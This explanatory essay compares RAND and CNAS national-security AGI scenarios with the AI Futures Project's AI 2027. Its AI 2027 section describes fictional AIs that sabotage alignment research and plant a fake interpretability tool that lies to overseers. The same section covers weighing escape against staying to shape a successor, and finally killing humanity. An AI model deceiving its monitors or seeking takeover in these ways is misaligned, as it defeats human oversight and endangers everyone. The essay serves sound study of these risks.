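# National-Security and AI-Safety Scenarios of AGI Compared

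## Who writes AGI scenarios and what the main terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all intellectual work. An AGI scenario describes in detail how such AI might arrive and what might follow, including who builds it, who gets hold of it, and how it affects everyone else. Two groups have written well-known scenarios. Researchers at defense and foreign-policy think tanks write mainly for governments, usually about the balance of power among states. Forecasters who worry most about people losing control of advanced AI write stories with dated events about AI companies and their systems. Here, "security scenarios" means the think tanks' work and "safety scenarios" means the forecasters'. The groups overlap and read one another's work, and some of what they write would fit under either name.

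### The organizations and their readers

RAND, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, grew out of a 1940s project for the U.S. Army Air Forces and has advised the American government on defense ever since. It began its AGI initiative in December 2023 to study how the U.S. government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd take no position on when or whether AGI will come. They want RAND to treat it as a real possibility because assuming otherwise could leave the country "intellectually bankrupt" if it arrives. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now runs the initiative and has held hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Philanthropic gifts and RAND's operating income fund it.

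Two RAND studies matter most for the comparison. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sketches eight futures that differ in how many actors build AGI and which countries end up stronger. The team, from a neighboring RAND center on technology and security policy, wrote for officials who might find the subject too odd to plan for. Early on, they quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". In these games, a simulated National Security Advisor leads people playing decision-makers through an invented crisis that is also a sign of movement toward a world transformed by AI.

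The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy. Its *Featured Reports* in 2026 cover AGI alongside munitions procurement and the shrinking number of American veterans, which suggests that the intended readers are people in government with many other concerns. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) analyzes how AGI could shift power between the United States and China and ends with recommendations to American policymakers.

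The AI Futures Project is younger and far smaller, with a staff of about seven. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, founded it after breaking with the company in mid-2024, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Most of the project's money comes from one large individual donor and the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its first big publication, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, with two endings. Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier, and the group put it on a free website in the hope of starting a broad public argument. The group also runs its own four-hour tabletop exercise. The project's *About Us* page lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among past players, along with congressional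 staffers and journalists. Its second big publication, *AI 2040*, is a story about an American–Chinese agreement to slow AI down.

So a group of safety forecasters has written up an arms-control deal, CNAS counts loss of control among the ways AGI could change the balance of power, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. The five documents, in order of publication, are these:

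| Published | Document | Authors | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2025 | *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Dated story with two endings |
| July 2025 | *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* | Pavel and colleagues | Eight short futures, each with its assumptions |
| October 14, 2025 | *Infinite Potential* | Predd and colleagues | Report on a series of crisis exercises |
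| July 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | Dated story built around a policy proposal |
| August 27, 2026 | *Superpowers and AGI* | CNAS | Analysis of five mechanisms and four phases |

Other works cover what these leave out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that surveys the field, is the most useful for vocabulary. Language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Its counterpart on the safety side is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model that forecasts when AI systems will reach certain milestones and how fast they will improve afterwards.

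### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, or when it will happen, that people can later check. An example is "There is a 40 percent chance that AI will write all the code at some leading AI company by the end of 2030." A scenario is a detailed account of a possible future, with or without a probability attached. For example, a navy might work through how a blockade of Taiwan would unfold without predicting that one will happen.

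The five documents differ in how closely they follow this distinction. Pavel and colleagues write that their futures "are not meant to be predictions". They prioritized impact over likelihood and deliberately kept some improbable futures, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe may call for a response. CNAS assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will come.

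Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, declare that "our goal is predictive accuracy". *AI 2027* is a scenario doing the work of a forecast, with separate estimates of dates and speeds behind the story. They concede that it shows only one of many possible futures, and in November 2025 they added a note for readers who had taken the title too literally: 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. (The two come apart whenever a forecaster allows for a long tail of late dates.)

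*AI 2040* is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", since the group does not expect governments to carry out the plan. But the group does intend the later part of the story as a conditional forecast of what would happen if they did. That forecast could be refuted only if Washington and Beijing carried out the plan and events then went quite differently.

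Whether a document makes predictions may matter less for planning than it seems. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. Planners pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat AGI forecasts the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues also appeal to the military's Taiwan war games, but add that concrete predictions let people look back years later and see who was right.

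### Why "AGI" does not always mean the same thing

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI "capable of performing any intellectual task that humans can perform". CNAS says the term generally refers to AI that reaches "human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks". *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, defines it as systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work".

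The words *any*, *a wide variety* and *most* set very different standards. Suppose a system could draft contracts, keep accounts and write software as well as the people now paid to do so, but could not learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a new employee does. It would surely meet the CNAS definition. It might well meet that of Negele and colleagues, depending on how much useful work turns out to need that kind of learning. It would not meet that of Pavel and colleagues, because learning a job is an intellectual task that humans can perform. Analysts using these three definitions could therefore agree on what the system can do and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

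The wording also does not specify which humans AI is being compared with. Sarma and colleagues distinguish definitions based on a typical worker from those based on the best expert in each field, a much higher bar. Wording can greatly affect forecasts. In one survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of full human-level AI produced median dates 69 years apart.

All the authors acknowledge that AGI is hard to define. Pavel and colleagues say in a footnote that they are more interested in the effects of very capable AI than in defining AGI. The AI Futures Project handles the problem by forecasting narrower milestones. One is the "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A later one is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These milestones are easier to argue about than AGI, though testing an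 AI on "virtually all cognitive tasks" would still be hard.

### Terms for what comes after AGI

*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It would have the kind of lead that chess programs already have over grandmasters, but in law, engineering, military planning and nearly everything else. In the AI Futures Project's model, a superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

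*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the usual dispute is over how long it takes. Sarma and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by duration, calling a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months to years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, calling takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Even that slow takeoff means growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Pavel and colleagues use the word more loosely, and "AGI takeoff" in their study often seems to mean little more than AGI's arrival and first effects.

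An *intelligence explosion* is a fast takeoff in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. Suppose AI capability doubles in eight months, then in four, then in two. If this pattern continues, any number of doublings fits within sixteen months of the start, until some physical limit intervenes. If instead each doubling takes longer than the one before, because good research ideas get harder to find, the explosion dies out. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model produce both outcomes. Pavel and colleagues again use the term more broadly, to mean a moment when AI makes innovation accelerate across many fields at once.

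*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into firms, armies and governments, which takes money, time and reorganization. In the standard example, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, according to research cited by Sarma and colleagues. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, though signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Takeoff and diffusion can run at different speeds. AI could improve very quickly inside a company while hospitals and ministries changed little, and outsiders would then have trouble seeing how far it had advanced.

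*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. In a minor case, developers might reward a coding system whenever a program passes its tests, and the system might learn to tamper with the tests. Safety forecasters worry about misalignment in a system far more capable than its developers.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system does not necessarily cause it, since the system's owners may notice the problem and switch it off. Not every containment failure counts as loss of control either. OpenAI has disclosed what CNAS calls the first publicly known incident of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, in which the models got onto the internet without authorization and hacked their way further. In the scenarios, the term usually refers to something much larger and lasting. The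 AI Futures Project writes in *AI 2040* that it does not expect humans to keep effective control of superintelligent systems if the present race among companies continues.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A spy who copies them can run the same AI as its developer, given enough chips, and the developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. The AI Futures Project's exercise opens with China having stolen the weights of an American company's superhuman coding system. Pavel and colleagues note that because weights are so easy to upload and download, AGI could also spread widely if its owners chose to let it.

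### The questions that divide the documents

The documents differ on when AGI will arrive, which some writers decline to predict, and on what drives events afterward: AI systems that do AI research, or the slower process of people and institutions learning to use AI. They also differ on who or what poses the threat. It could be a rival state or a misaligned AI, and *AI 2040* adds a handful of people at the top of an AI company. A related difference is how far AI systems act for themselves, since an AI that only does what its owner wants makes for a very different story from one with its own plans. Finally, the documents differ on what counts as a good outcome. An American official might be content with a secure lead over China, while someone whose main fear is losing control of AI would want to know whether anyone could still switch off the leading system.

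## AI 2027, one dated path to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, AI systems that do AI research drive events, the gravest threat is a misaligned AI, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues tell the story in dated episodes, beginning in mid-2025, just after they published it. In the ending they found more plausible, nearly everyone is dead by the end of 2030.

### From personal assistants to automated research

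In the first episode, companies sell AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, though often badly. Coding agents are more useful. OpenBrain, the fictional American company the scenario follows, is building the world's largest data centers, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. Its executives concentrate on AI that is good at AI research, because automating more of their own work would let them extend their lead over those rivals and China faster. Agent-1, which the company releases in early 2026, needs close management, like a scatterbrained employee, but it already makes OpenBrain's research noticeably faster.

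In mid-2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to catching up in AI. He begins merging the country's AI research into a collective led by a company called DeepCent, with a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence officers think they have perhaps one chance to steal OpenBrain's model weights before the company tightens its security, so they pass up Agent-1 and wait for a better model. By the end of the year a cheaper version of Agent-1 has disrupted the job market for junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest in Washington against AI.

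Agent-2 appears in January 2027 and never finishes training, because OpenBrain updates its weights every day. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The company cites this danger as its reason for keeping Agent-2 in-house, but executives also want it for research. In February OpenBrain shows it to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. The president decides against nationalizing the company and adds security requirements to its defense contract, but these come too late. Chinese operatives use an insider's credentials to copy the weights from about 25 servers in under two hours, taking roughly 4 percent of the file from each. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

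Kokotajlo and colleagues measure what follows against four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
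| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman coder. By June most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add, though the best still have a better sense than Agent-3 of which experiments are worth trying. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public, which mostly dislikes the company. Agent-4 follows in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any human.

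Agent-4 is also misaligned, because its training rewarded success at tasks more reliably than honesty. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain's written rules. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment research, as if they had been sabotaging it. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team doesn't have proof, but it wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Doing so could lose OpenBrain its lead, because DeepCent is only two months behind.

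In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The committee's vote determines which of the two endings follows.

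### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other ending, the committee chooses to slow down and humans stay in control. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. In November Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around a single goal, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is superb at office politics. It supplies a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which passes every test and falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless. China's leader, now also afraid of misalignment, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning. By December senior officials are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. AI 2027 says this is probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

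In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones in which AI systems direct the building of factories and robots, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, makes a deal with Agent-5, and in 2029 the two propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two AIs, though the governments think it will look after their citizens. People live very well for a while, with most diseases cured and poverty ended. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to further construction, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill the survivors.

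Lifland, one of the co-authors, said on the AI-safety podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the superintelligent AIs wait so long to act because they are in no hurry and want to be sure first that they can survive without people. He also thinks the bioweapon is incidental, because he considers the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything.

### How the group wrote it

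Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Scott Alexander began volunteering in October, according to Astral Codex Ten. They wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, repeating this many times. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result.

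Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its coding forecast relies on a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks AI can handle, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a person years, with 80 percent reliability. This result depends heavily on the acceleration. If the length kept doubling every four months, an AI that could do one-hour tasks would be able to do 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days, after two years.

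Five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, accompany the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits them with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to debate. Lifland gave AXRP a more mixed account. The computing estimates came early and went more or less straight into the story. For Agent-4's goals, the group listed several hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalls that they gave it only a 10 or 20 percent chance. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 would have required a lot of rewriting. They therefore served mainly to explain reasoning the group had already used, although the takeoff work also helped space out the milestones. The story's date came first, from Kokotajlo's own estimate, so the timelines supplement is not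 independent support for it.

The security forecast uses RAND's scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026, safe only from low-priority attacks by capable hackers. By the time China is planning the theft, OpenBrain has reached level 3, which is meant to stop insiders and top criminal groups. Stopping a determined state takes level 4 or 5. This safety scenario's account of the theft therefore rests partly on a defense think tank's analysis.

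The effort of rewriting also helps to explain why OpenBrain has such a comfortable lead. OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its competitors when the project began. That gap had narrowed by publication, but the group left OpenBrain's lead unchanged because reducing it would have affected every later episode. Lifland told AXRP that he now thinks a close race among companies is more likely, and that the group could probably have foreseen this.

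### What the authors claimed for it

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered AI 2027 as a prediction, not advice. They reject many of the choices people make in both endings, though they think slowing down is better than racing. They included a hopeful ending partly to show what success might look like. According to Lifland, they also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were.

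The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later and differed from one another. Kokotajlo's had been close to 2027 when the project started but had moved later by publication, and Lifland's was around 2031. Replying to readers a few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained part of the gap with an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening. None of these belongs in a story made up of likely events, because each will probably not happen. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, and any of them could delay AGI. So a story in which the most likely thing happens at every step will tend to reach AGI too early. Lifland has since said that the group probably should have included more wild events, even though critics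 would have seized on them.

Their confidence also falls as the story goes on. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. After that, they think AI could plausibly improve up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Finding the first half convincing is therefore no particular reason to trust the race ending.

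The AI Futures Project promised $100 to anyone who found an error in AI 2027 and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered bets, and one skeptic, Diego Basch, has bet $100 that no superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028.

### Who decides, and who is missing

In AI 2027, very few people make the most important decisions. In January 2027, apart from spies, only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Just ten of those employees work on alignment. OpenBrain's leaders choose to automate research and keep their best models secret. The president declines to nationalize the company and later refuses China's offer of a pause. China's leader centralizes his country's research, and ten committee members decide what happens to Agent-4.

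After that, the AI systems make most of the important choices, starting with Agent-4's decision not to escape. Lifland explained on AXRP that an escaped AI would have far less computing power than the AIs still inside the companies and might get caught. By staying, Agent-4 can shape its successor. As executives and officials come to rely on that successor, the AIs can take over the company and then the government.

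Congress holds hearings of a sort but changes nothing. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. The British government has an agreement to see new models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined deployment as release outside the company, so it shows the government nothing. America's closest intelligence partners get limited access in August 2027, mostly as a goodwill gesture in case of conflict. The armed forces buy OpenBrain's services, move units around Taiwan and draw up a plan to attack Chinese data centers, but no general's decision alters the plot until 2028, when commanders accept weapons that Agent-5 designed.

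Some of these absences follow from the story's speed. The committee votes only about a month after the first clues about Agent-4 appear, and few legislatures could pass a law in that time. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that if things go this fast, safety will depend on a company's leadership, its alignment team and how much its other employees are willing to complain. If the takeoff lasted ten years instead of one, there would be time for elections, lawsuits and treaties, and leaving them out would be hard to justify.

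### Two readings of the plot

Max Harms agrees with most of the story. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic one. His main complaint is that the story is "unrealistically smooth". He expects more chaos, less competent government and less public understanding than *AI 2027* depicts. He also doubts that one company would be so far ahead, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties. He thinks China would be content to follow closely behind without using valuable spies to steal model weights.

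Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a fast enough intelligence explosion a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability. That may be true, but it does not show that any company would have a lead of months, and Lifland has since moved closer to Harms's view. In a close race, several companies' AIs might keep one another in check, but each company would find it harder to slow down alone. Agent-4 would gain less by staying put if it were one of three equals, unless the government came to trust only one of them, which Lifland thinks it might.

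Harms also thinks Agent-4 would escape, because it would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered escape and think it would usually do an AI more harm than good, but they admit they could be wrong, for example if aligning a successor proved too difficult. Kokotajlo later replied to a similar objection that trying to break out while researchers were gathering evidence would be extremely risky. The disagreement matters for planning a defense because guarding against an escape is quite different from noticing that a trusted system is giving bad advice.

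*Review: AI 2027*, in Inference Magazine, accepts that AI will progress quickly but rejects the plot as a "backwards rationalisation" of how a singularity could happen. The reviewer argues that American officials would be alarmed by a decisive advantage over China, not jubilant as in the story, because great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence. He thinks other countries would be more than "background extras", partly because companies must sell their best models to pay for research and so could not keep them secret. He also finds the story less frightening than intended because its disasters require irresponsible leaders.

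AI 2027 works forward from the present, which partly answers the charge of backwards reasoning. But Lifland told AXRP that most of the team already expected misalignment when they began, and that it is hard to change one's mind. On secrecy, Kokotajlo and colleagues' reply to another critic, Anton Leicht, also applies here. They expect the intelligence explosion to take only about a year, and think private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. They cited Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion that had never released a product.

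The reviewer's point about irresponsible leaders is weaker than it looks. The committee has inconclusive evidence and a rival two months behind, and many sensible people might vote to continue. The reviewer finds it hard to say what a responsible leader should do, and observes that responsible and irresponsible choices look much alike from a distance. He thinks the politicians are too reckless, whereas Harms thinks they are too sensible.

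Harms also quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who criticized AI 2027 for making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and therefore more likely. He takes the worry seriously, and agrees that nobody should assume countries must race or cannot make binding agreements. But he believes the scenario's "race" ending, and thinks forecasters should say what they believe.

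## RAND's eight futures and the question of who gains power

*AI 2027* follows one company along one chain of events. In their RAND study, Pavel and colleagues describe eight futures in a few paragraphs each, without characters or dates. They cite Kokotajlo's team among those who had already published detailed scenarios, and wanted to show officials a wider range of outcomes.

### Planning from assumptions

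The team drew on assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for the U.S. Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by projecting trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argued that this works only when the world is fairly stable. Their method starts with an existing plan and has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
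2. Work out which of them could fail within the planning time horizon, the furthest date the plan considers.
3. Define signposts, which are events that would clearly show an assumption weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption from failing.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure anyway.

In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the steps using the example of a couple planning dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. It also assumes that their unreliable car will get them there. Taking the car to a mechanic is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action. To find good hedges, planners use scenarios in which an assumption has already failed.

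Pavel and colleagues say only that they "drew inspiration" from this method, and they changed it considerably. They began with futures instead of a plan and listed the assumptions behind each one. They set no time horizon, although Dewar and colleagues say planners need one before they can judge which assumptions are vulnerable. One of RAND's assumptions, that the United States keeps its lead in AI research, is much more likely to hold for one year than for twenty. The team also left readers to work out most of the signposts. The exercise may still be useful, since Dewar and colleagues had found it worthwhile to stop before the last step, just to get people thinking differently about uncertainty.

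The team began with academic papers, but scholars had written little about AGI and geopolitics, so it added statements from companies, journalists and technologists. It then drafted some scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, including former officials, and revised them.

The interviewees saw an earlier set of futures instead of the final eight. It was sorted by whether people succeeded in governing AGI. One future was a "New Renaissance" of discovery under human control, and another was a halt to development. In the others, AGI dominated, one country or alliance seized it, or nonstate groups used it to create a "neo-medieval" world. The interviewers asked which outcome was most likely and which was preferable, but the study reports general themes instead of a count of the answers. The experts disliked treating the outcome as a simple American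 win or loss. Virtually all of them doubted that society could absorb the disruption from even a well-aligned AGI. They disagreed about whether a multilateral laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics organization, could work, and about whether the United States should instead try to stay permanently ahead with a few trusted partners.

### Two axes and eight futures

RAND's eight futures, the final set of scenarios, focus on who gains power. They differ in whether AGI development is centralized in a single actor or small coalition, or decentralized among several actors. They also differ in what happens to the power of the United States and its adversaries, with a halt to development as another possible outcome.

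| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Neither gains | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralized** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: America and its allies adopt AGI faster than rivals and restrict their access to chips | *Cold War 2*: China draws level with the United States | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI spreads to almost anyone, and states struggle to cope | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both great powers evade |
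| **Centralized** | *The New '90s*: Washington and American companies control the most advanced AGI | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralized governments, and China's influence grows | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape human control and take power | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and moves toward war |

The second axis was new. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), by a RAND team with some of the same members, had sorted its four scenarios only by who controlled AI development: American companies, the U.S. government, Chinese organizations or an international consortium. That team also thought AI had no obvious inputs for governments to control, because computing power was widely available. By 2025, RAND treated chip export controls as one of the main ways Washington could affect how many actors build AGI.

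Pavel and colleagues measure power in relative terms. If AGI doubled American output and tripled China's, Americans would be much richer, but that future would probably belong in the column for adversary gains. The team considered a separate category for futures in which both sides grow stronger at the expense of the rest of the world, but folded it into the columns for American and adversary gains, reasoning that such growth often favors one side.

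### Cold War 2

In this future the United States and China lead AI development. Each tries to deny the other research and resources, but they end up with roughly equivalent AGI. The United States keeps pace with China economically and militarily but no longer has a clear edge. The two governments compete for influence through investment and infrastructure, and try to lock other countries into using their AGI. Both deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines while tensions continue over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so a miscalculation could start a war. Both think slowing down is too risky, and there is little room for cooperation on safety.

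This requires AGI to be easy enough to build that China can produce a credible alternative to American systems, but too expensive in chips, data centers and electricity for anyone except large companies and states. Pavel and colleagues also assume that rivalry will lead states to weaponize AGI, as they did other technologies in the first Cold War, and that differing safety standards make a catastrophic failure more likely. They suggest greater openness about AGI development and Track Two diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts).

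Counting a tie as a gain for America's adversaries makes sense only because China starts from behind. An Indonesian or Brazilian official might classify the same future differently, since two powers competing for customers may offer better terms than one.

### The Wild Frontier

The Wild Frontier differs from Cold War 2 mainly because AGI turns out to be cheap. Export controls fail and new producers learn to make advanced chips. Models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal the weights, or training proves easier than expected. Governments, companies, criminals and political radicals all use AGI, and some actors build superintelligence. The leading developers try to control theirs, but others take more risks. People give AI systems tasks too complicated for any human to check, and some systems malfunction badly enough to damage critical infrastructure. States use up their resources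 responding to these problems and lose power to everyone else.

Pavel and colleagues expect safety to suffer because the many developers would apply different standards, or none, and competition would push them to put performance first. They mention systems that show users everything is working while pursuing goals their developers never intended, so misalignment is a danger in this future as well as in The AGI Coup.

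RAND compares The Wild Frontier with American fears in the 1960s that many countries would follow China in testing nuclear weapons. Far fewer did than feared, partly because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to make. The Wild Frontier has no such bottleneck, since even advanced chips are plentiful. The cost of training a very capable model therefore seems an obvious indicator of whether this future is approaching.

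The study makes a better case that The Wild Frontier would overstretch the United States than that it would weaken America's adversaries. In Authoritarian Advantage, RAND assumes that AGI helps governments watch their populations and manage social disruption. If that were also true in The Wild Frontier, Beijing might cope better than Washington, and this future would belong in a different category.

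### The Corked Bottle

This future begins with an AI accident, such as a large malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments agree to restrict AGI development and allow international monitoring of their data centers, somewhat as states accepted limits under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and China both sign the treaty but cheat, continuing their work on AGI at a slower pace. Verification is patchy, so each watches for indirect evidence of cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. Both want to use AGI militarily but struggle to test it well enough to rely on it. Each considers breaking the treaty openly.

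The accident has to happen early enough for governments to act, and alarm them enough that they do. AGI must also stay expensive or difficult to build, because otherwise the treaty could not keep it from nonstate groups. The rivalry between the United States and China has to continue after the accident. Pavel and colleagues say this leaves the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that RAND researchers developed this thought experiment in the 1950s.

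In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Suppose each government values cheating alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual cheating at 2 and restraint alone at 1. Cheating is always worth one point more than restraint, so both cheat and end up with 2 instead of 3. Now suppose secret development also carries a risk of accidents that lowers the value of cheating by 1.5 on average. Cheating is then worth half a point less than restraint whatever the other side does, so both do better by not cheating.

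Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a more elaborate model of the race. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The cheating in The Corked Bottle is therefore plausible but not inevitable. It depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own secret program is, and in this scenario both have good reason to worry because a disaster has just happened.

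The Corked Bottle also fits poorly in the halt column. The study defines a halt as development that stops before AGI exists and so has no effect on geopolitics. In this story, development continues, countries cautiously deploy the results, and suspicion about AGI keeps the great powers close to a break in relations.

### Mushroom Cloud Computing

In this future, Chinese leaders fear that China will never catch up with America's growing lead in AI. American restrictions on chips are hurting China's economy, and the leaders worry about keeping control at home. They might respond by stepping up their efforts to control Taiwan, which dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, and threatening to take the island by force. Despite the title, nobody launches a nuclear weapon. The scenario ends with the risk of uncontrolled escalation and never describes how a war would stop AGI.

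Pavel and colleagues' main precedent is Pearl Harbor, where Japan's government, facing American sanctions and what it saw as encirclement, decided that war was better than decline. They also cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities, as cases of states taking military risks to keep a dangerous technology from an opponent. These are weaker parallels, because neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that China's nuclear arsenal and its dependence on world trade could restrain it.

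An attack would also have to work. The team assumes that controlling a few key points in the AI supply chain is enough to hold back a rival's program. If it isn't, AGI probably spreads to many actors anyway, and the attacker has much less to gain.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent someone else's. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China tries to prevent an American monopoly, which by this analysis is the less likely case.

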